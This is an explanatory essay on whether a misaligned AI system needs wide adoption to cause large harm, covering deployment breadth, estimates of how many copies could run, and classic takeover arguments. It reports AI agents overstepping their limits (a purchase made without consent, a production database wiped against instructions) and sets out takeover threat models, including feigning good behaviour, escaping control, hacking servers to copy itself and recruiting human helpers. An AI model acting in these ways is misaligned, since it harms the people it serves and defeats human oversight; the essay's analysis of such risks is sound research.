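# Does a misaligned AI system need wide adoption to cause large harm?

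## Define wide adoption and large harm

A misaligned AI system pursues goals or takes actions that its developers did not intend. Researchers disagree about how much the danger depends on how widely people use the system. Some argue that a capable enough system could do catastrophic damage from inside the company that built it, with few users or none. Others answer that such a system would lack the necessary infrastructure and access, and that people and tests would have to confirm its plans at too many points. The dispute matters in practice because policymakers have mostly focused on when a system reaches customers. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, that this focus overlooks earlier use, since companies first use their most advanced systems internally.

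Some of the disagreement comes from how people define the terms. "Wide adoption" can mean a billion people asking a model questions, or one company running thousands of copies of a model on its own machines. "Large harm" can mean a billion-dollar loss or human extinction. Two people can both be right if one thinks a few copies could cause the loss and the other thinks extinction would require AI systems in use throughout the world.

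### Misalignment and the forms of deployment

Misalignment can occur without malice or a hidden plan. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) describes a small instance. A user asked Operator, an OpenAI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself), only to find the cheapest option for a purchase. Operator bought the goods without asking, although OpenAI had trained it to seek consent before irreversible actions. The worrying cases are those in which a system persistently pursues an unintended goal and conceals it. Developers cannot rule these out, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), because they have no clear method for training models to reliably pursue the intended goals, and because models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. Misuse, in which a person directs a system to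 do harm, is a separate problem. So is an ordinary malfunction, which can be just as harmful but involves no unintended goal.

A model consists of weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A copy is one running instance of the model. Thousands of copies can run from the same weights at once, and any fault in those weights is present in all of them. A correlated failure occurs when many copies fail in the same way because they share weights, training or a trigger.

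Deployment comes in three forms, and OpenAI's GPT-4 went through all of them. Internal deployment is use inside the company that develops the system. Stix and colleagues note in their report on internal deployment that OpenAI's staff had access to GPT-4 for six months before its release. Limited release gives access to a chosen set of outside organisations. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it at first offered the model's image-reading ability only to Be My Eyes, which makes an app for blind people. Public release opens a system to anyone who signs up, pays or downloads the weights. GPT-4 reached this stage when paying ChatGPT subscribers could use it for text. During the six months before launch, there was an internal-public gap, a difference in capability between the systems a developer runs for itself and those the public can use.

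Legal usage can differ from this. California's frontier AI law, for example, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use does not count as deployment under that law.

### The four parts of breadth

Deployment breadth, meaning how widely a system is used, combines four quantities: how many users it has, how many copies are running, what permissions it has, and how much people depend on it. Each can be high while the others are low, but they often rise together, so they are easy to mistake for a single quantity.

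Users are the people and organisations that give the system work. The number of users is a poor guide to how many copies are running. A company can run tens of thousands of copies of a model internally even if the model has no customers. Anthropic had roughly 30,000 internal research and engineering agents in August 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. A popular service whose customers each ask one short question a day needs far fewer copies than it has customers, because one copy can serve many people in turn.

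Permissions cover both what a copy is allowed to access and what it is able to access, including files, networks, money, machines and computing power. The *Playbook* by Stix and colleagues separates affordances (the resources and opportunities in a system's surroundings) from permissions in a narrow sense (the authorisation to use them). This helps an engineer decide which of the two to restrict, but judging harm requires considering them together, because a copy may still be able to use an open network connection that it is forbidden to use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* sorts permissions by what a copy does with them. A copy may read a company's code and research results, write new code or tools, or execute actions, from merging its own code into the company's systems to operating a robot.

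A chatbot with a billion users might hold almost no permissions if it can only return text. It can still cause harm because people act on what they read, but only through their decisions. An internal agent that can alter the training code for the next model may be used by only one company, yet it has far wider permissions. Stix and colleagues expected internal systems to hold wider permissions than public ones and possibly have weaker safeguards. They called this speculative because companies had published almost nothing about their internal arrangements. If they are right, a system with fewer users can have wider permissions, so the number of users would be a misleading measure of risk.

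Dependence is how much people and institutions rely on a system and would suffer if someone switched it off. One electricity grid that needs a model to balance its load creates more dependence than a hundred million people who use the model to write birthday poems. Dependence gives a misaligned system no new abilities, but it makes stopping the system more disruptive. A grid operator who suspects a fault may hesitate for days before shutting the system down, while a casual user would stop using it immediately.

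### The levels of harm

California enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that one of a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in lost or damaged property. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the act, contains this definition, and a bill analysis by the California State Assembly gives the same figures. The common shorthand "50 deaths" leaves out serious injuries and property damage.

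The model must also do one of three things in the incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. Help with a weapon is mostly misuse, while the other two describe what a misaligned system might do. California's definition covers a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment" and sets no minimum number of users, so an incident can qualify even if the model is not widely adopted.

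The *Playbook* distinguishes three degrees of loss of control and places each event on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun.

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. One of their examples is a coding system that wiped a company's production database after its users had told it to change nothing.
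- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though people can still contain it at a price. In one scenario from the literature, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually pull the systems offline, and recovery takes a long time.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be.

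Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in losses. They took the figure from a 2011 US national risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. They also reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that matched some definition of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the cost. Eight of these were bounded loss of control, four ended in extinction, and none fell below the line.

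They plotted the 12 on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100, with $1 at the bottom and $550 trillion, their figure for extinction, at the top:

position = 100 × log(dollars) / log(550 trillion)

On this scale, $1.4 billion scores 62. The 38 points above it cover a range of almost 400,000 to one, though they look like a modest part of the graph. A disaster that costs $2 billion and a war that costs $100 trillion are both "bounded", but there is little reason to expect the same answer for both about whether wide adoption is necessary. The authors also used one dollar estimate for both axes, so the plot cannot separate a severe harm that is easy to stop from a milder one that is hard to stop. They say that their boundaries are not exact and that they expect finer categories within the bounded class.

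Takeover means that AI systems gain lasting power that humans can no longer reverse. Extinction means that no humans are left. The two need separate terms because takeover could leave everyone alive, and an engineered disease could cause extinction without any AI system holding power. The *Playbook* sets human disempowerment aside as too uncertain, so a permanent takeover with survivors has no clear place among its degrees. Such a takeover is too permanent to count as bounded and falls short of extinction, the main example of strict loss.

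How much adoption a system needs may differ between levels of harm, mainly because of persistence. A system has to succeed only once to cross California's line, perhaps before anyone has noticed, but to take over it has to keep withstanding everything that governments, companies and individuals do after they notice. Wide adoption plausibly matters more for takeover, since a system that runs in one building is easier to switch off than one on which half the economy relies. But persistence, as the *Playbook* defines it, includes both the difficulty of stopping the AI system and the difficulty of stopping the process it has set off. An engineered pathogen would go on spreading after someone had shut down every copy of the system, so a harm of that kind could be very large even if the system didn't survive for long.

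### Three positions

The positions in the dispute are easiest to compare by the least capability that a system of a given breadth would need to cause a given level of harm. Capability means what a system can do when it tries, and one common measure is the length of the tasks it can finish. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours.

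One position is that an AI system with hardly any users could still cause large harm if it were capable enough, and that some possible system would meet this high bar. Such a system could find its own money, machines and human helpers through persuasion, theft or trade. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* observes that classic analyses of AI risk rely heavily on a strong form of this assumption, that the systems in question could take over the world very easily and by many different routes. If takeover is not that easy, a system's choice between attempting it and refraining becomes considerably more complex.

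The opposing position is that an AI system below some level of adoption cannot cause large harm, however capable it is. Defenders of this position argue that large harm requires factories, laboratories, power supplies and armed forces, which intelligence alone does not provide. They also argue that a plan needs verification before it takes effect, either from people and institutions or from real-world tests. A design for a new weapon may fail on the first ten attempts, and a system confined to one company has few ways to make those attempts without being observed.

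A third position is that wide adoption lowers the capability AI systems need to cause large harm. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 post "AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined" argues along these lines. As summarised in *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, it supposes AI systems of only human-level ability that are useful across many jobs and quickly rolled out, with enough servers left over from training to run up to hundreds of millions of them for a year. Takeover would then depend on their numbers, rather than on superhuman intelligence as in other accounts. The analysis, which describes itself as a non-specialist view, finds the takeover plausible but doubts that such large numbers are critical to it.

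This third position is compatible with either of the others. The required capability could fall as breadth rises and still be attainable at zero breadth, or it could fall only after adoption passes some minimum. Because breadth has four parts, the required capability might also fall steeply as permissions grow but hardly change as the number of users grows.

The first two positions conflict over whether a system can take the access it needs or must wait for people to grant it. The *Playbook* leaves this open. In its "state of vulnerability", some trigger could lead to loss of control. This state exists when AI systems either have acquired sufficient resources and permissions or could acquire them independently.

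### One model in two settings

A hypothetical model with illustrative figures makes these distinctions easier to apply. Its developer trained it with 5×10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with decimal places. A chip that performed 10^15 FLOP a second would need about 16,000 years to finish the training, so developers use many thousands of chips at once. The total is five times the threshold of 10^26 operations above which California's act classes a general-purpose model as a frontier model. It measures the computation used in training and does not determine how many copies of the model run afterwards.

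In case A, only the developer's staff use the model. In case B, the same staff use the same weights, and the developer also sells access to the public.

| | Case A: internal only | Case B: internal and public |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 2,000 staff | the same staff, plus anyone who signs up |
| Running copies | 30,000 | 3 million in total |
| Permissions | the company's code, data and computing clusters | the same for internal copies; for the others, whatever customers connect |
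| Dependence | the developer's own research | the developer's research and its customers' work |

Case A has 30,000 copies, or 15 for each of the company's 2,000 employees. Case B has a hundred times as many copies and includes all of case A's internal deployment, so releasing the system does not by itself remove a danger that already exists inside the company. Release might help people find the danger sooner, because customers and outside testers see behaviour that the employees miss. It also adds 2.97 million copies, most of them with narrower permissions than the first 30,000.

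## Count the copies that can run without customers

The 30,000 copies in case A can run without customers as long as there are enough chips, and a company that has just trained a large model has a great many. Training a model takes vastly more computing than running one copy of it, so when training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run many copies.

Holden Karnofsky started from this imbalance when he estimated that hundreds of millions of human-level copies could run for a year. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his site Cold Takes, uses Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing it would take to train and run an AI system that transforms the economy. Karnofsky imagined a single system, arriving around 2036, that could do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do.

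### The formula and its inputs

The calculation is a single division:

copies = training compute ÷ (compute per copy per second × seconds in a year)

In footnotes, Karnofsky puts training at 10^30 FLOP and running one copy at 10^14 FLOP per second. Over a year, or about 3.15×10^7 seconds, one copy uses about 3.15×10^21 FLOP. The compute used for training could therefore run roughly 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky compares this to more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and to between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population.

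Both inputs are uncertain. Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run one copy is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and using her estimate instead would cut the result to 30 million copies. His figure for training compute is about ten times the amount her report projected would be available in 2036. Karnofsky says her central assumptions would give more copies overall, presumably because they also put the training requirement much higher.

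The formula assumes that the developer can use as much compute to run copies over one year as it used for training. A company that owns its chips already has the hardware, but one that rents them has to pay again. If it has spent nearly all its money on training, it may be unable to run many copies at first, though it could probably raise the money if its system could do most office jobs.

The one-year period is also arbitrary. If training took 100 days, the chips can repeat the training run's computing every 100 days, so they could run 3.65 times as many copies at once as the formula gives. The calculation assumes that chips run a model as efficiently as they train it, and it ignores memory. A large model may need several chips just to hold its weights, even if one chip could do the arithmetic for ten copies.

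### The invented model

The invented model took 5×10^26 FLOP to train, 2,000 times less than Karnofsky's. If each copy uses 10^14 FLOP per second, the formula gives about 160,000 copies running for a year. That would take about 16,000 chips, each performing 10^15 FLOP per second and running ten copies.

Changing the compute per copy by a factor of ten changes the answer by the same factor in the other direction:

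| Compute per copy (FLOP per second) | Invented model: copies for a year | Invented model: copies at once, if training took 100 days | Karnofsky's model: copies for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1.6 million | 5.8 million | 3 billion |
| 10^14 | 160,000 | 580,000 | 300 million |
| 10^15 | 16,000 | 58,000 | 30 million |
| 10^16 | 1,600 | 5,800 | 3 million |

At 10^14, the 30,000 copies in case A would use about a fifth of the one-year budget, leaving the rest for training the next model. At 10^15, they would need nearly twice the budget, although the chips from a 100-day training run could still hold them all. So the developer can plausibly run case A without selling anything, but it would have little compute left over if each copy needed a lot of compute to run.

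In case B, by contrast, running 3 million copies for a year would take about 19 times the training compute, even at 10^14. The developer would have to acquire many more chips, and customers' payments would presumably cover much of the cost. A misaligned system that gained control of the developer's clusters could take over the computing power that had been serving the public. Wide adoption can therefore raise the number of copies such a system could run, even if no customer gives a copy any useful permissions.

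### A world with many AI systems and a world with few

Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that the systems want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it, and he leaves the reasons for later. He estimates how large such a force could be, but his numbers are not evidence that one would form. Someone who expects copies to have conflicting goals, or expects people to catch the first few that misbehave, can reject his conclusion without disputing his arithmetic.

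He also treats 300 million as a starting point. Copies that can do skilled work could earn money and rent more hardware, and they could research ways to run more copies on the same chips. He thinks the population could reach billions.

In an appendix, Karnofsky responds to the objection that people could switch the servers off. He considers two kinds of world. In one, companies use huge numbers of copies throughout the economy, and the systems mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together. People could still shut down the few places where most of the servers are, so the systems need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers and build equipment without interference.

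He suggests several ways to get one. The systems could recruit people, by persuasion, threats or promises, to rent servers and buy property in their own names. They could exploit security holes in a company's servers so that the machines did other work while appearing to do the company's. Or they might already operate drones and other military equipment, and use it to defend territory. Only the last requires wide adoption. A system used by one company could try the other two, although it would have fewer people to recruit and fewer servers to hide on.

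In the other world, people deliberately restrict human-level AI to a tiny share of the available computing power. Karnofsky calls this "in many ways even more dangerous". A single system could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit some human allies and start earning money. The allies would then rent more servers, and to an outsider the operation might look like an investment firm running trading software. The number of copies could grow quickly because few other AI systems would be competing for server space.

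The argument depends on why there are so few AI systems. If there are plenty of suitable chips but most are used for other things, an escaped system could rent them, as Karnofsky supposes. If there are few AI systems because suitable chips are scarce, it would have much less room to grow. The system must also be able to break into well-defended servers and copy itself out before anyone notices, which would be hard with only human-level ability. Karnofsky thinks cybersecurity is poor enough for this to be a serious worry. If he is right, the number of copies a developer chooses to run is a poor guide to how many there could eventually be.

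### Copies that reason for longer

Karnofsky wrote before developers began to improve their models by having them reason at length. OpenAI's o1, announced in 2024, works through a problem before it answers, and does better on difficult mathematics when it can use more computing on each problem. The computing a model uses while it runs is called inference compute. If developers rely on it for further progress, the compute per copy in the formula goes up, so fewer copies can run.

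Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, raises this objection in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He considers a model that needs a hundred times as much inference compute. The chips that trained it could then run only a hundredth as many copies as they could of an equally capable model that gained its ability in training. The invented model would drop from 160,000 copies to 1,600, well below the 30,000 in case A.

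The extra computing does buy ability. Ord offers a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten and pre-training is the initial stage of training, mostly on text:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

A hundredfold increase in inference is two orders of magnitude, so it is equivalent to 1.4 orders of magnitude more pre-training, or about 25 times as much. A developer that chose this route over a larger training run would also have fewer training chips to run copies on afterwards. The extra inference and the smaller number of chips both reduce the result of the formula.

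Ord's objection also casts doubt on the growth that Karnofsky expects after the first year, which requires copies to earn more than they cost. Each tenfold increase in inference may make a system up to ten times as expensive to use, and the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. In that case, there would be little profit to spend on more chips. Researchers would have some time to study the systems, and governments would have some time to see them demonstrated, before they changed society.

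OpenAI's costs suggest that this concern is realistic. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) put the median researcher's use of coding agents in October at $2,400 a day, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI calculated the figure at the prices it charges customers, so its own costs are probably lower, but the amount is already on the scale of a salary, for agents that still fail at many tasks.

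In a revised version of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) adds that it might be better to think of the copies as slower rather than fewer. Suppose the invented model performs 2.5×10^12 FLOP for each token (a fragment of text that a model reads or writes) and writes 40 tokens a second, which comes to 10^14 FLOP per second. If it has to write 100 times as many tokens to solve a problem, the developer can still run 160,000 copies, but each takes 100 times as long. Total work falls by the same factor in both descriptions, but the risk may differ. People have more time to notice what a slow copy is doing, while a few fast copies could finish an attack before anyone responds.

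The reduction might be smaller or end sooner, for two reasons. Ord himself notes that a developer can adjust inference to the task, using 1,000 times the usual compute on a hard mathematical problem and no extra on an easy one. A population of copies could do the same, with a few planning at length and many carrying out simple steps with little compute.

The other reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to reproduce the results of a slower one. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Its model judged positions quickly, and a search procedure used the model thousands of times to look many moves ahead. The search played better than the model alone but took much more computing. DeepMind then trained the model to predict what the search would choose, which gave the model much of the benefit without most of the computing, and repeated the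 process. If this works as well for general reasoning, developers would do the extra computing during training, and later versions would need little enough computing to run in large numbers. Go has clear rules and a winner, so it is an easier case than most research or planning. Even so, Ord's objection is more convincing for the first months of a new system than for the years after.

### Amodei's millions

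In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a much higher number of copies than the invented model would reach. He defines "powerful AI" partly as a model whose training resources could run "millions of instances of it", each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He says this number matches the size of the computing clusters he expects by about 2027.

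Amodei first published this definition in 2024, and Ord argued that longer reasoning would reduce its "millions" of copies. Amodei repeated the definition in 2026 without a calculation, so the later version does not answer Ord's objection. A hundredfold cut would reduce a few million copies to tens of thousands. If the copies slowed down by that factor instead, those that had worked at 10 to 100 times human speed would work at 0.1 to 1 times human speed.

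Accounting for speed also brings Amodei's estimate closer to Karnofsky's. Three million copies working at 100 times human speed would do as much in a day as 300 million working at human speed, if nothing slowed them down. Amodei acknowledges that the physical world or the software they interact with may slow them down. The country of 50 million geniuses in his essay is part of a thought experiment about national security, not an estimate of how many copies could run.

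### What the companies report

Published counts of internal agents are far lower than either estimate. Anthropic had about 30,000 in August 2026, one ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's 300 million. This doesn't refute Karnofsky, because he estimates how many copies a developer could run of a later system trained with far more compute. Anthropic's figure is the number it was actually running. Developers also need their chips to train new models and serve customers.

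OpenAI publishes a ratio of agent work to human work instead of a count of copies. In September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays, each eight hours of running time, for every human workday. Pistillo and colleagues report that the ratio had reached 5.7 by November. *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), from the news site Infobae, instead describes the later figure as 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per calendar day, which would include weekends.

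The number of copies depends on which days the ratio covers. If it applies to every calendar day, each researcher has an average of 1.9 agents running at any time. If it applies only to working days in a five-day week, the average is about 1.4. At these rates, the 2,000 staff in case A would average about 2,700 to 3,800 agents running at once, around a tenth of the 30,000 in the example. Peaks are higher. Infobae reports that two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran four or more agents simultaneously at their busiest.

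These are the companies' own figures. Pistillo and colleagues point out that developers disclose such information voluntarily and sporadically, each using its own metrics. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and says they cover most but not all use of coding agents. It also counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who manage projects. The figures are good evidence that large internal deployments exist, but a poor basis for ranking the two companies.

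### Why a copy is not a worker

The figure of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher measures how long agents run, not how much they accomplish, so it shouldn't be read as 5.7 extra employees for each researcher. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* gave the same warning when the ratio was 3.1. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds a full workday to the total.

AI agents often fail. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents, working on their own, completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of those to write code for running and serving models. These rates might overstate the agents' abilities, since researchers may choose to delegate the tasks that agents do well.

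The count also depends on how a company divides up the work. An agent can start other agents to handle parts of its task, so one request from one researcher may add a dozen copies to the total. Pistillo and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations that describe how fluids move. Their running time adds up to 110,000 eight-hour days, or about 440 years of work for one person at 250 days a year. The agents also generated 130 billion tokens, about 41 a second each, which Pistillo and colleagues estimate would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. The project is therefore eight to ten times larger when measured by reading time than by running time, and neither figure is an estimate of how long mathematicians would have needed to solve the problem.

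Idle time also complicates the comparison. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic finding that sessions with its Claude models spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If Anthropic's 30,000 agents include waiting sessions at that rate, only about 6,000 would be working at any moment. The lower number is more useful for estimating how much research the company gets done, but it may be too low for estimating what misaligned copies could do, because a copy pursuing its own goal would not have to wait for a person to reply.

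## Ask whether a small deployment could be capable enough

A developer can run tens of thousands of copies of a model without selling access to anyone. Whether those copies could cause large harm depends on how far ability can make up for a lack of users, outside permissions and dependence. Karnofsky's takeover argument relies on enormous numbers of copies with roughly human ability. An older argument relies on ability itself, and it has four premises:

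1. A system much better than people at certain mental skills could use them to gain power.
2. One developer could build such a system while everyone else was still far behind.
3. The system could obtain money, machines and human helpers that nobody had given it.
4. It could do so before people noticed and stopped it.

If all four are true, a system with hardly any users could take over. Some lesser disasters would be possible even if one or two were false.

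### From intelligence to power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He says a system would need a "decisive strategic advantage", which he defines as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination" (quoted in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading guide to the book).

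Bostrom names six "cognitive superpowers" that could lead there. *Superintelligence 8*, the next part of the guide, lists them with their uses:

- intelligence amplification, to make itself smarter
- strategising, to reach distant goals and overcome opposition
- social manipulation, to win support and escape human control
- hacking, to steal hardware and money
- technology research, to create military force or surveillance
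- economic productivity, to earn money

A system has a "superpower" only if its skill substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so hacking better than any human hacker would not be enough. Under this definition, it is almost trivial that a superpower brings power. It is harder to say whether any system could acquire one. Bostrom thinks a system could start with a narrow set of skills and use them to build the others, for instance by using a talent for AI research to give itself social skills.

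His takeover scenario has four stages, none of which requires the AI to have customers. Researchers build a "seed AI", which becomes more and more useful for improving itself. It then takes over most of that work and gains whatever superpowers it lacked. Next it prepares in secret by making a long-term plan, pretending to be well-behaved and, if necessary, escaping human control. Finally it acts openly, perhaps by killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

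Bostrom also argues that a patient, unified agent with no opponents would need no more than human-level intelligence to keep expanding. Nearly all of the capability in his scenario is therefore needed to overcome opposition, and anything that weakens the opposition reduces the capability required.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis rejects the inference from intelligence to power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans spectacularly more power over other animals. Davis replies that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom compares a superintelligent machine and a person to a person and a mouse, but Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be the better comparison, since elephants are far more intelligent than mice but do not rule them.

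Readers of the guide added that people living 20,000 years ago had brains like ours but little of our power, because most of that power came from knowledge that later generations accumulated. Another reader answered that those people had already spread across the planet, as chimpanzees never did. The objection is weaker for a modern language model than for an isolated mind, because the model learns from a vast amount of that accumulated knowledge during training. But a civilisation's power also comes from its factories, its institutions and the people who run them, which a model doesn't get from training.

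### Whether one project can outgrow the rest

A superpower is a lead over everyone else, so even an extraordinary system would lack one if other systems were nearly as good. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether one project could get so far ahead. Their posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), where "foom" means a very fast rise in an AI system's ability.

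Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that plans to develop a set of tools that help improve one another, and to keep the best versions for its own developers. It would continue in private until its costs were low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. This is close to case A, in which a developer uses its best model mainly to build better ones. Hanson asked what could persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success, given that mutual improvement among tools had substantially changed the world's growth rate at most three times in history.

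Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have had such a head start with such an important technology, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. If AI is similar, wide use helps make a system capable, and a developer that keeps its system private gives up part of that help.

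Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far a leader can pull away from its competitors. The gap grows if early wins make later wins easier (cumulative advantage), or if quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It shrinks if information leaks, competitors share standards or firms need one another's products. He thought farming and industry had produced less lopsided results than some earlier innovations mainly because information had come to leak more easily. Yudkowsky accepted these factors and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He believed recursivity and cumulative advantage together explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not.

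Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect an AI project's gains to stay inside it:

- **Generality.** Human-level performance in a field such as biology research draws on a whole mind, so a system that could do that job could learn many others. He therefore did not expect a network of narrow AI systems that could match a person only by trading with one another.
- **Poor exchange.** Two AI programs with different designs cannot easily swap what they have learned. It is much easier for a system to modify its own code than to sell the modification to a system that works differently.
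- **Feedback.** Human brains have stayed the same while technology has advanced. If computers did the research, each advance would speed up the next, and he expected progress to become faster than exponential.

He also argued that if he was wrong about exchange and many AI systems improved together, people would still be in danger, because nobody could install the improvements in a human brain. A country that can't adopt its neighbours' technology falls behind no matter how many neighbours it has. This changes the conclusion about breadth, because the threat would come from AI systems spread through the economy rather than from one system in one building.

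Hanson expected the economy as a whole to speed up, with the benefits going to many firms. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says he expected a gradual revolution in which each invention gives other people a starting point for the next. Hanson and Yudkowsky met again in 2011 to debate whether the first to have an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. Hanson thought it quite unlikely that one team could find a design innovation powerful enough to take it from tiny to world takeover within a few weeks, according to a summary quoted in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*.

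A simple calculation shows how much depends on leaks. Suppose a project starts with one ten-thousandth of the rest of the world's productive capacity, and both grow exponentially. The time it needs to catch up is

time = log₂(10,000) ÷ (1/project's doubling time − 1/world's doubling time)

If the project doubles every month and the rest of the world doubles every 20 years, the project catches up in about 13 months. If leaks and imitation let the world double every two months, catching up takes 27 months. If the world's doubling time is only 10% longer than the project's, it takes 12 years. Yudkowsky would reject the assumption of steady doubling, but even an accelerating project has to outpace everyone who can copy it. Grace notes that until a system does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world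 is improving about as fast as the system until then.

Developments since 2008 support Yudkowsky on generality, because the leading AI systems are general models that can write code, translate and answer questions about biology. But Hanson was closer on how much projects would exchange. Developers download one another's published weights, train models on the outputs of other models and copy methods from research papers, so much more passes between projects than Yudkowsky expected. One company could still make a breakthrough and keep it secret. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects to Hanson's whole method and questions whether we can learn much about AI from trends in past economic eras. If that doubt is justified, the evolution of the human brain, on which Yudkowsky relies, is probably not a much better guide.

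A small team may be unable to outcompete the rest of the world even if it is far more productive. The reading guide estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to do so. The AI researcher Paul Christiano commented in the guide's discussion that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of total output. A billion dollars multiplied by 10,000 is $10 trillion, and world output in 2014 was roughly $80 trillion. Christiano added that a team only 1,000 times more productive would be smaller than the world's militaries.

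Another reader replied that a project need not outproduce everyone, because it could concentrate on the few resources that matter most, such as armies, or steal what others produce. Christiano thought a government was more likely to confiscate the assets of an economically dominant company than to let it rob the world. He allowed that a sophisticated AI system might do well in an all-out conflict with an unprepared world, but he expected people to be better prepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible.

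### Small forces that recruited large ones

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks this way of counting resources is misleading, because small groups have beaten much larger ones without first outgrowing them. His 2020 post for the research project AI Impacts, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, uses three cases from the early sixteenth century, though he warns that he is not a historian.

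| Leader | Own force | Local support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–1521 | about 500 at landing; about 1,000 in the final assault | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors in the final assault | captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 at arrival | Inca generals and a puppet emperor | took the Inca capital within a few years; Spain's control was complete in 1572 |
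| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–1513 | usually about 1,000 | allies from local conflicts | seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean |

Cortés defied his superiors and landed with 13 horses and a few cannons to conquer an empire of several million people. He took the emperor hostage in his own palace, then had to go to the coast and defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. After fighting his way out of Tenochtitlán with heavy losses, he allied with the city of Tlaxcala and returned the next year with a huge army. Pizarro persuaded the Inca emperor to meet him, then ambushed and captured him. Afonso faced enemies who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

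Kokotajlo attributes these victories partly to technology that was better than the opponents', "but not that much better", and partly to skill in strategy and diplomacy. He suspects the skill came from experience. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been capturing African ports for decades, while the people they attacked had never dealt with anything similar. By analogy, an AI system somewhat more cunning than its opponents might take over without revolutionary weapons.

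Critics objected that smallpox was the main reason the Spanish won. Before Pizarro arrived, an epidemic killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir, and their deaths set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Over the following years, disease may have killed 60 to 90% of the Inca population. One critic also pointed out that Europeans conquered little of Africa, where people had immunity to Old World diseases, until the late nineteenth century.

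Kokotajlo replied that the invaders' odds would still have been terrible. If an empire outnumbers its invaders by 10,000 to one and loses 90% of its people, it still outnumbers them by 1,000 to one. He added that Afonso won without an epidemic. The critic answered that losing 90% of its people can do more than make a society ten times smaller, because its chain of command may collapse. He also thought that seizing ports was much less remarkable than conquering an empire.

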